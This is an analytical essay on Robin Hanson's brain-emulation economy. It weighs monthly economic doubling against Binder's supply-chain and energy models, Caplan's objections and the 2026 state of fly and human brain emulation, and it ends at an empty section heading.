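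A machine worker's earnings have to cover the interest on its computer and the computer's loss of value. If computer prices halve every two years, wages do too. In Hanson's main example, the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year and output by 45%, so output per worker falls. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, describes the same pattern for ems.

A wage near the cost of hardware need not be tiny. In an economy that doubled every month and reinvested everything, capital would earn about 830% a year. Even a $1,300 computer would then have to bring in about $11,000 a year.

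Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that talented people now receive. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than janitors partly because lawyers cost more. In a passage from his book quoted by Econlib, Hanson reasons that the most able ems can be as plentiful as any others, so employers of ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Pay would still compensate for the cost of training. He expects wages to settle near hardware cost by the time about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs through their copies, provided that enough ems agree to be copied and don't band together to limit competition. Total wages would still become a larger share of world income because there would be so many workers.

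While computers do only a few jobs, their work makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so human wages rise. Wages fall once machines can do most of those jobs too. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years.

### Why faster minds add little

Ems could think a thousand times faster than humans, but this alone would not make their economy grow a thousand times faster. Hanson lists the belief that it would among the "growth myths" in his book. He treats an em's cost as proportional to its speed, so the money that pays for one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead pay for 1,000 ems at human speed, and both choices buy the same number of hours of thought. L in the production function counts hours of work, so it is the same in both cases.

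Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* applies this to a popular scenario in which a million researchers, each thinking a million times faster than a human, together do as much thinking as a trillion people. Each would cost at least a million times as much as an em at human speed, so Hanson points out that the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could afford them.

Running workers faster would still help growth, mainly by shortening delays where work has to wait for a design or decision. A design that takes a human team a year would take the same team less than nine hours at 1,000 times human speed, although concrete would set no faster. Hanson expects em firms to speed up workers on whichever part of a project falls behind. Each month of delay doubles the productivity that capital needs, so saving several months of planning would be worth a lot.

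### A larger economy or a smarter one

An economy can grow by adding workers and machines or by using them better. Most long-run growth so far has come from better methods. *The Age of Em* describes em growth as "driven less by innovation, and more by em population growth", and in *Researcher Returns Diminish* Hanson considers a case in which each contributes half. In that case, a year of monthly doubling would multiply both inputs and their productivity by 64, so output would grow 4,096-fold. At today's pace, methods would take 90 years to improve 64-fold. If methods did not improve at all, the whole 4,096-fold increase would have to come from more ems and equipment.

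Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly distinguish AI that lets capital "self-replicate" from AI that lets it "self-improve". Replication alone can give steady growth. When ems also do research, the feedback between population and ideas that Kremer proposed for human history applies to them too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating if β + λ/φ is greater than one, where β measures how much output rises when all capital, including workers, increases, and λ/φ measures how far research spending raises productivity as ideas get harder to find. They put λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, so growth would keep accelerating with any β above 0.68. Hanson's 2001 model avoids this acceleration because he assumes diminishing returns and, in its main version, a fixed pace of technical progress. A steady monthly doubling therefore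 needs inputs that yield nearly constant returns and research that adds only modestly to growth. How much research would add is a separate dispute about AI progress.

An economy could be thousands of times larger than today's without containing a single mind smarter than the smartest human. China's economy is hundreds of times larger than Iceland's, and the difference isn't due to intelligence. Hanson expects nearly all ems to stay near the range of human variation, though employers would mostly copy extremely able people. In his 2008 article, he states that very rapid growth requires only machines that do most mental tasks as well as humans do.

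Much of the extra output would also be mundane. When a reader asked on Econlib what ems would produce, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means hardware and its upkeep. More minds would still allow more specialists and more research, so an economy of human-level ems could discover things that ours can't, though we can't infer from its size alone how wise or capable its members are.

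### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" when he reviewed it for Econlib in June 2016. He listed zoning, other regulation, natural resources and location among hundreds of bottlenecks that would slow such growth, and said that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He also argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero, and that the evidence from 3D printers and past growth modes was far too weak to raise it much. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a later Econlib post, he said the economy would never double in a single year, whatever happened with AI.

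Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he argued, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world, which would be an enormous incentive to remove them. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He put the chance of monthly doubling, if ems arrived, at one in a million at most, and accused Hanson of applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for.

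Hanson's historical answer shows that bottlenecks can be removed, but not that they can be removed quickly. People had centuries to remove the obstacles to industrial growth, while the em economy would have five to ten years on Hanson's timetable. Fast ems could do thousands of years of planning in that time, which would help with legal and organizational problems, but a mine would still have to open within the same five to ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged Caplan in the comments to name a bottleneck whose capacity no technology could double in a year. Caplan's claim that output will never double in a year depends on such a bottleneck, and he hadn't named one. But Yudkowsky relied on molecular nanotechnology, which is a much larger assumption than Hanson's copied workers.

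Caplan also predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him. He may well be right about monthly doubling, but many growth models contradict his view that ems could hardly raise growth at all. Faster, Please! quotes the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones, who wrote in 2014 that growth rates "could explode" if capital replaced labour entirely. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds the same result in a wide range of models. Erdil and Besiroglu see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. But they define "explosive" as more than 30% a year, a doubling about every 2.6 years, which is some thirty times slower than Hanson's monthly pace. Even the economists most open to his mechanism therefore give little direct support to his number.

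*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls work with these models useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, one side notes that US growth stayed near 2% a year through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the arrival of computers. This is good evidence against expecting every major technology to speed up growth, but weaker evidence about ems, because none of those inventions let factories make workers.

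Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, develop the bottleneck objection most fully. Jones wrote in 2014 that growth could explode, but he and Tonetti now stress "weak links", tasks that hold back total output even when machines do everything else extremely well. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their estimates that output might be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Gradual automation leaves some tasks to humans for a long time, and those tasks become the weak links. Ems could do almost any job their originals could from the start, which would remove most of the weak links in labour at once. The remaining weak links would be physical and legal, such as ore, permits, power stations and the time it takes to build a factory.

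## How fast factories and power plants could copy themselves

Hanson bases his doubling time of a few weeks partly on a second calculation, of how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that factories usually take between a few weeks and a few months to double physical capital. He reasons that if factories could make the workers too, the whole economy could grow about as fast as its machinery already can.

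Mass is a rough measure of copying, though, because a plant that stamps out its own weight in car doors every month has not built a second plant. That would take presses, motors, a building and a power supply, and the firms that supply them would have to expand too. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounted for all of this in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He found that an economy that no longer needed human workers could double about once a year with today's production methods.

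### Counting the whole supply chain

Governments publish input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Binder used US tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors. He added data on how much equipment each sector needs, how fast that equipment wears out and how many hours it runs. He then calculated the maximum reproduction rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

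For an economy with only one product, the calculation would be:

g = (1 − u − w) / k

Here g is the yearly growth rate, u is the value of inputs used up per dollar of output, w is the value of equipment worn out per dollar of output, and k is the value of the equipment needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If u is 50 cents, w is 5 cents and k is 75 cents, the economy grows at 60% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in 14 months.

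In the full model, tables of numbers replace u, w and k, because steel mills need electricity, power stations need machinery and machinery needs steel. Binder looks for the mix of sectors that can grow fastest together without any of them running short. In that mix, construction rises from about 5% of US output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. If labour were free and factories ran the same hours as now, this economy would double every 1.1 years. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

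Binder's figures for individual sectors suggest why Hanson's range is so much faster. In a version of the model where plants run around the clock and nobody builds offices for human staff, machine shops have a payback time of 19 days, meaning that 19 days of their output would cover all the machine-shop products needed to replace them, including those their suppliers need. The payback time is 18 days for iron and steel and 29 days for machine tools. But the economy as a whole takes seven months to double under the same assumptions, because a new machine shop also needs a building, metal and power. Hanson's "few weeks to a few months" is believable for one kind of factory whose suppliers can already deliver whatever it orders, but much too fast for an economy that has to copy the suppliers as well.

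### Adding workers, fuel, delays and consumption

Binder then drops the assumption of free labour and adds other costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
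| Robots and computers replace workers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New capital takes time to start working | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could service machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

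Replacing workers adds little to the doubling time because the replacements are cheap compared with what they produce. Binder assumes a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000. Working nearly all the time at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumes 10^15 calculations a second are enough to match a human brain, so one large server could replace more than a hundred workers. Ems might need far more computing, because they reproduce the brain's own signal processing instead of finding the cheapest way to do a job. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double every 2.1 years at today's operating hours instead of every 1.2. Cheaper ems could not shorten the doubling time much, since even free labour leaves it at about a year.

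Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later, and growth falls to a little over half its maximum. The reduction might be smaller in an em economy, because most of what ems buy is hardware, which counts as investment, and electricity, which the model already treats as a running cost. The human owners of capital would do much of the remaining consumption, so growth would depend on how much of their income they spent.

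In the fast-growing economy that Binder describes, most output is machinery and buildings for the next round of factories, so consumers need not buy it. That addresses one reader of the series who asked who would buy a car every other day. But somebody still has to want all those factories, perhaps to keep up with a rival or carry out an enormous project, and Binder's calculations can't establish that anyone will. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood".

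### Ore and fuel

Fast growth would force miners to dig poorer ore, which takes more equipment per tonne. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital for the same output, and iron mines about one and a half times. This would barely slow the economy, because metal mining uses so little of its capital.

Oil is a bigger problem. Making the machines and buildings for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow that much in two months. There is plenty of coal, but burning it on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

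The table doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to allow for poorer ore and scarcer fuel. That allowance looks too small for energy. Binder also calculates what happens if solar power and four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 prices, replace fossil fuels. With round-the-clock staffing, and before any deduction for delays or consumption, the economy then doubles every 18 months, compared with 12 in the table. Nuclear power gives 17 months. Another reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed. An economy that had to give up fossil fuels would therefore grow more slowly than his main figures suggest, unless it found a much cheaper way to produce power.

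### Methods chosen for fast growth

All these figures are for industries that keep their present methods but use robots in place of people. Managers chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. They would choose differently if labour became nearly free and capital could double in a year. Binder then estimated how much this would help.

Factories staffed by robots need no offices, canteens or payroll departments, and Binder is most confident about this saving. He also assumes that the average plant could become more like the best-run plants in its industry.

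Making equipment less durable could save more. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billion-fold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years. The machine would do most of its work when it was a negligible part of the economy, so the materials that made it durable would have been more useful in a second machine. Hanson likewise expects the em economy to have less durable capital, more single-use products, and buildings that go up quickly from standard modules and don't last as long as ours.

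Cheap labour would also make some old methods worth reviving. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one, but tied up less capital for each tonne of steel. For most of the last seventy years American industry has bought machines to save labour, so its maximum reproduction rate has more than halved. Binder found 97 sectors whose products were similar enough to compare across the decades, and used his model to find the best method for each from five years between 1947 and 2017.

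Combining these changes gives a maximum growth rate between 100% and 200% a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder thinks methods already in use, or used in the past, could not produce much faster growth. This range accounts for construction delays but assumes people reinvest everything. If consumption slows growth by the same proportion as before, the doubling time becomes roughly seven to fifteen months.

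The estimate is less reliable than the earlier one. It relies on uncertain figures for how flimsy equipment can be before it becomes useless. Binder also takes measurements of how firms respond to small changes in wages and applies them to a fall of more than 90%, and he does not recalculate how quickly the new methods would use up ore and fuel.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only when it has the right mix of industries, and today's rich countries have too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the fastest way to change the mix while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He measures progress by energy output, since everything else needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

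If robots could do all the work tomorrow, machinery and metal production would double within months. Energy output would take 4.3 years to double at today's operating hours, or 2.4 years with plants running around the clock. Realistic construction delays would raise the 2.4 years to about four. Later doublings would come faster. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

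Saving more speeds up growth only until people reinvest about 70% of output, when the machinery and construction industries are already expanding as fast as they physically can. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials gains a few months at most, since most of the buildings are in use and houses are of little use for building factories.

These results match Hanson's forecast of how long the transition might last, but not of how fast the economy would grow afterward. He expects the economy to be doubling every month within about five years. In Binder's model, energy output has doubled only once or twice by then, and the economy is approaching a rate of about one doubling a year. Better methods would shorten the transition, as would any factories investors built before automation was complete. The time firms need to learn to run construction sites without people would lengthen it.

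### Why delays limit very fast growth

A factory that takes two years to build is an inconvenience in an economy that grows by 3% a year. In one that doubles every month, output would grow almost 17 million-fold before the factory opened. With all output reinvested, the growth equation with delays simplifies to:

g = A·e^(−gτ)

Here τ is the delay and A is the yearly output of a unit of capital, so the capital's payback time is 1/A. With a three-month delay, the last factor is 0.84 in an economy that doubles every year, so the delay has little effect. In an economy that doubles every month, the factor is only one eighth.

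The table gives the payback time that capital would need for each speed of growth.

| Delay before new capital starts work | To double every year | To double every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 527 days | 44 days |
| One month | 497 days | 22 days |
| Three months | 443 days | 5.5 days |
| Six months | 373 days | 16 hours |

For the economy to double every month despite a three-month delay, machines, buildings and power lines would have to produce output equal to their own value in five and a half days, on average.

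Better machines do little to offset long delays. An economy productive enough to double every month if new capital started work at once would double only every 2.4 months with a three-month delay. If every machine then became twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to 1.7 months. Shortening the delay to one month instead, with the original machines, would reduce the doubling time by about as much.

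Builders could shorten delays a good deal. Tesla's Shanghai factory went up in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could complete most large buildings in three to six months. Because builders use some of the materials only near the end, the average delay is about half the construction time, or two to three months. That is short enough for an economy that doubles every year but far too long for one that doubles every month. Hanson's quickly built modular buildings and the machinery inside them would have to be in place within weeks. Even with fast ems planning the work, furnace linings would have to cure and new chip plants would need time to reduce their defects.

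### How fast an energy system could reproduce

Binder looked at energy to see what might be possible with better technology. A power system cannot grow faster than it can produce the energy needed to build more of itself. Solar farms with today's silicon panels take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them, but much of that energy goes into making them last 25 years.

Binder designed a solar power system to last only one year. Its panels are a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron batteries, which discharge by rusting the iron and recharge by reversing the process, store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry power 1,000 kilometres. If making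 the materials took as much energy as it does today, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in 10.4 days.

Factories have to make the film, batteries and cables, and making those factories takes energy too. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads the cost over years of output. In a fast one, most factories are nearly new and have made very little so far. Binder captures this with a payback time that rises with growth:

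payback time = P + gQ

P is the 10.4 days for the system itself, g is the growth rate per day, and Q, here 154 days², measures how much energy it takes to build the factories. The fastest growth rate is one divided by the payback time, or 5.4% a day, which doubles the system every 13 days. If building the factories took no energy, doubling would take seven days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

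Other versions of the system, with and without storage or long power lines, double in 9 to 23 days. Even if materials spent up to twelve days in transit at each step, the range would be about ten days to a month. Energy therefore does not rule out monthly doubling. But several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody makes two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and the battery's catalyst would have to last a year but has been tested only for hundreds of hours.

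Distance is a particular problem for Hanson's scenario because most ems live in a few very dense cities. Sending stored solar power 3,000 kilometres instead of 1,000 raises the payback time from about 10 days to 28, before counting factories or delays. Monthly doubling requires a payback time of no more than 44 days. The first few doublings could use nearby land, but the solar fields would soon be very large.

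They would also run out of space. Binder estimates that panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times the 18 terawatts he assumes for an energy system the size of today's. That allows fewer than nine doublings, so an economy that doubled every month and used energy in proportion to its output would cover every continent with panels within nine months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out sooner, after two or three doublings, though producers could extract iodine from seawater and engineers could probably design panels without caesium.

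In *Brain Emulation Economies*, Hanson describes "enormous room to grow." Ems would have that room by today's standards, but rapid doubling would use it up quickly. Hanson's history of growth modes suggests an era of eight to sixteen doublings. Land-based solar power could support sixteen if half the growth came from using energy and materials better, because energy output would then have to double only eight times. If growth came almost entirely from adding ems and machines, the economy would need another energy source well before the sixteenth doubling.

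Faster power systems alone would not make the rest of the economy double monthly. In Binder's model of today's methods, making energy free cuts the doubling time only from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then set the limit.

### Robots and chips

Binder has not made a similar calculation for robots, vehicles or computer chips. Their supply chains are longer than those for plastic film or aluminium, and he accepts that they could slow growth more than energy does.

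Current robot production gives only a little guidance on how fast robots could build more robots, because it reflects how many robots customers want today. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* finds that output has recently doubled about every three years on average across the main types. Output of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but makers produced only about 16,000 of them in 2025, and a tiny industry can grow quickly by drawing on the suppliers of much larger ones. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, an established product whose output doubles about every eight years.

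Chip production is more disputed. Some of Binder's readers think advanced chip production would be hard to double even once a year, because the plants are very complicated and some of their equipment takes a long time to make. One suggested that a shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also identifies chip production as probably the slowest of the feedback loops by which AI could improve AI.

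Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy. If chip plants take longer to build than other factories, builders can start more of them early. Robots might also be able to use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make than the most advanced ones. But he concedes that his tables may not show the problem, because they can combine chip-making with larger industries that expand more easily.

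Binder's reply is weaker for ems than for robots. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy because he assumes that one server can do the work of more than a hundred people. In Hanson's economy, the workers are ems, which run on computers and spend much of their income on hardware. If running an em takes far more computing than Binder allows for a worker, chipmaking becomes one of the largest industries, and its growth rate limits that of the whole economy.

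The simple silicon switches in Binder's solar design give some idea of the difficulty. The plant that makes them must run for 151 days to use as much energy as it took to build, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter. In an economy that doubled every month, the average plant would be 44 days old, so building the switch plants would take more than three times as much energy as running them. Plants that make advanced processors are even more complicated.

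### Faster routes

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe growth in three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots run the factories, and finally molecular-scale machines build things directly. For the second stage, the paper tentatively gives a first doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", assuming current physical technology and plentiful AI to do the thinking. That estimate matches Binder's result for existing methods. The amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, so monthly doubling would come somewhere between ordinary robots and molecular machines.

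Living things show that rapid copying is physically possible. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter pointed out that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days and proposed growing robots from living tissue. Some algae double in a couple of hours. Binder answers that algae can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. An industrial economy has to do all three, so the growth rate of algae is a poor guide to how fast such an economy could grow.

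Another proposal comes close to Hanson's monthly doubling with more familiar machines. An engineer who commented on Binder's series had estimated that a machine shop with human staff could copy itself in about a year. He shortened this by running the shop around the clock and using less durable equipment, but his largest gain came from making everything smaller. At the same cutting speed, a tool crosses a part one fifth as long in a fifth of the time, so a miniature shop can copy itself about five times as fast. Together, these changes cut his estimated doubling time to about five weeks. The tiny shops would spend most of their time making more tiny shops, and a few would make the equipment for full-sized goods.

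This idea suits Hanson's scenario unusually well. He expects an em running at 1,000 times human speed to find a body about a millimetre tall the most natural to control, so small factories would already have workers of a suitable size. But the engineer noted that ovens, electric motors and processes that depend on the flow of heat don't speed up in the same way. The engineer's estimate also covers only a machine shop, not the mines, power stations and chip plants that a whole economy needs, and Binder's figures show how much those can add.

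### The distance to monthly doubling

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Monthly doubling would be about twelve times as fast, and four to eight times as fast as the highest rate he finds possible with known methods, before subtracting what people consume.

Delays make the technical gap larger than these ratios suggest. If new capital took an average of three months to start work, the delay equation implies that doubling every month would require capital 20 to 50 times as productive as in Binder's four-to-eight-month economy. If builders could cut the delay to one month, 5 to 13 times would be enough. The slow end of Hanson's range, doubling every three months, is much easier to reach. With a three-month delay, it would require capital about two to four times as productive as known methods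 allow.

Hanson's factory figures therefore don't support monthly doubling as he uses them. He assumes today's factory speeds and adds copied workers, but even with unlimited workers, those factories would double the economy only about once a year. Doubling every month would also require new kinds of factories, probably smaller, flimsier and much quicker to build. Fast ems could design these quickly, but they would still have to build and test each design in calendar time.

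## Whether brain emulation comes before other AI

In Binder's fast-growing economy, robots and ordinary AI do all the work, and there are no ems. Hanson's scenario is narrower because it requires ems to become cheap while other AI still falls well short of human ability. If other AI reached human ability first, it would take over the jobs and speed up growth by itself, and ems would arrive in an economy that might have little use for them.

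### Hanson's timetable

Hanson defended the book by arguing that even if ems took many centuries, they would come before any other kind of human-level AI. An emulator can run a finished mind without anyone understanding how it works, while builders of other AI have to produce each ability themselves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he described intelligence as a large collection of specialised tools, with no single trick behind it.

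To estimate how long the collecting would take, Hanson relied on what AI researchers said about past progress in their own subfields. A subfield that covers a tenth of the distance to human ability in 20 years would take 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers a twentieth would take 400. His range for a typical subfield was two to four centuries. He knew that researchers often said 40 or 50 years when asked directly, but he distrusted those answers. He told AI Impacts that people named dates about twice as far off when asked when most workers would lose their jobs.

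He then converted centuries into economic doublings. Most growth today comes from innovation, so he assumed AI research would speed up along with the rest of the economy. Three centuries at 15 years per doubling is 20 doublings. If ems arrive when other AI is halfway there, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months at one a month. A typical em fits a career of a century or more into each doubling, so ems would experience at least a thousand years of history in those ten months.

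His reasoning amounts to a short formula:

length of the em era = N × T / (s × k)

N is the number of doublings' worth of innovation that other AI still needs, and T is the economy's doubling time. s is the share of growth from innovation, as opposed to adding more ems and machines, and k is the speed of AI research relative to innovation elsewhere. If N is 10, T is one month, and s and k are both 1, the era lasts ten months. If only half of growth comes from innovation, it lasts twenty.

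Ems might raise k, since researchers could study brain circuits in detail and try out variations. Hanson doubted that this would even double the relative pace of AI research, because programmers seldom learn much from reading someone else's tangled code. He also expected slower progress in computer hardware to have the opposite effect.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that other AI will have covered half the distance when ems arrive. If it had already covered nine tenths, two doublings would remain, and the basic calculation would give an era of two months.

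### An army of fast researchers

Some readers thought the book wasn't strange enough because they expected ems to finish building other AI within hours or less. Suppose a million ems, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher, all run at a million times human speed. If a thousand average researchers do the work now, progress becomes a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of research take a tenth of a second.

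One of Hanson's four replies is that the AI research would require the equivalent of a trillion ems running at human speed. An economy with a billion such ems would have to double ten times to reach that number, even if every em did nothing but AI research. At one doubling a month, the em era would last at least ten months.

He also argued that the same method would work in any field that doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes. Investors could speed up most other research too, so AI would advance only a little faster than the rest of the economy.

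The hundredfold difference in quality is also doubtful. Some researchers publish many times more than others, but that reflects how their careers turned out. Young copies of the same people working in other fields would differ much less. Differences in talent may matter more in pure mathematics, but that field accounts for a small share of innovation.

Finally, research has diminishing returns. Twice as many researchers may write twice as many papers without making twice as much useful progress. Hanson said that where economists have measured the effect, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. Most innovation also happens outside formal research, and countries that spend more on research don't clearly grow faster.

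The cost reply works against an army of a trillion ems, but not against a smaller, cheaper one. A million ems at human speed would be only a thousandth of a workforce of a billion, but would still outnumber today's researchers in the objectors' example by a thousand to one. If progress rose in proportion, they would finish the remaining 150 years of work in about eight weeks. With square-root returns, they would take nearly five years. Hanson still needs the cost reply as well as diminishing returns, because square-root returns alone wouldn't stop the full army, which would finish in under two days even without the bonus for quality.

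Hanson's claim that other fields would keep up with AI research looks weaker now than when he made it. Binder's results suggest that factories and construction delays would hold an economy with unlimited labour to about one doubling a year. AI research needs chips and electricity, but it can advance without waiting for new construction. If the economy doubled yearly and a million ems finished developing other AI in five years, the em era would last five doublings, half as many as Hanson expected.

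All of this assumes that brain emulations arrive while AI research still has a long way to go, and by 2026 there is a good deal of evidence about whether they will.

### How far emulation has got

Several teams have, in some sense, put a fly brain on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Hanson's ems have to be emulations, because employers would need them to behave like the original person in situations nobody has tested.

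An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of living neurons, and a model that fits the two together. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Max Schons, who led the work on that report, surveys all three and is the main source for the table.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete since 1986 | Some behaviours, in a simulated body |
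| Larval zebrafish | more than 70,000 | Scanned; people are still checking it | Basic whole-brain models |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | None for the whole brain | One column of visual cortex, 50,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | None | All neurons, much simplified, with guessed wiring |

The newest brain map is of a male fruit fly, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) calls it the largest to date. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to simulated legs. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article from a neuroscience conference, reports that one team has done this for all 96 leg muscles. When the virtual fly turned left or right, neurons that steer walking showed activity like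 that of real flies.

Within days of the map's release, people online had virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". One fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other tracks. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or how slow each one is. The best-known fly model, from 2024, gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all connections by one number that its makers found by trial and error. It's impressive that this model reproduces feeding, though the team had to silence most of the brain to do it.

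Memory is a bigger gap. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself, driven by a copy of 139,255 neurons. But as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, the fly can't form memories because the connections between its neurons never change. An em like that would be useless as a worker, since Hanson's plumber, for example, has to remember at noon what he found behind the wall at ten.

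### What a human emulation would require

The closest thing to a model of a human brain ran in 2024 at Fudan University in China. It simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Hanson's typical em would have to run 120,000 times faster than this simulation and use the brain's real wiring.

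Schons estimates that mapping a first human brain at today's equipment prices would cost about a hundred billion dollars. The total cost per neuron, now about $100 for small animals, would have to fall to a cent for a human map to cost a billion dollars. Recording every neuron in a living human brain isn't feasible. Even in worms, the best recordings capture only half the neurons. Researchers would therefore have to infer from dead tissue how neurons behave, and nobody yet knows how well that works.

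He expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, though he would not be surprised if the human emulation took 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. More funding would probably help the field, which has fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

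These dates fit Hanson's "within roughly a century" quite well. But Schons expects the first human emulation to be assembled from data on many brains rather than copied from one person. Hanson's economy starts with particular people whose skills and memories are worth copying. Emulating them would take another step, which nobody has put a date on.

Binder, whose growth estimates the previous section described, wrote a 2026 memo on whether emulation could matter during the arrival of human-level AI. He thinks emulation is unlikely to be ready in time, and would be surprised if it proved very valuable early on. He expects human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation later.

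His main worry is learning. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. The methods that show single connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change in a living brain. Small chemical differences, such as those caused by antidepressants, lost sleep or single genes, also affect how people learn or feel. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as a recognisable person and then gradually change, as if it were on a drug.

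Advanced AI could help with much of this. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, Binder thinks a human emulation would still take about six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. So AI could bring emulations forward by decades and still arrive before them.

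The early ems would also be slow and expensive. Binder estimates that one would need about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, mainly because the state of every connection has to be kept in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $40,000 an hour. He thinks such an em could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times what a senior professional charges. If computing prices halved every two years, ems would take 11 to 15 years to match that professional's rate, and much longer to reach the costs that monthly doubling requires.

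Making an emulation run faster is harder than running more copies of it. The simulation has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and the chips must exchange signals before the next step. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. At Hanson's 1,000 times, light could travel only 15 metres and back during a step, so ems that fast would need very compact hardware designed for brain emulation. Simpler models that imitate the full emulation might be cheaper to run, but Binder couldn't estimate how cheap they would get or how faithful they would stay over months.

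### How far other AI has got

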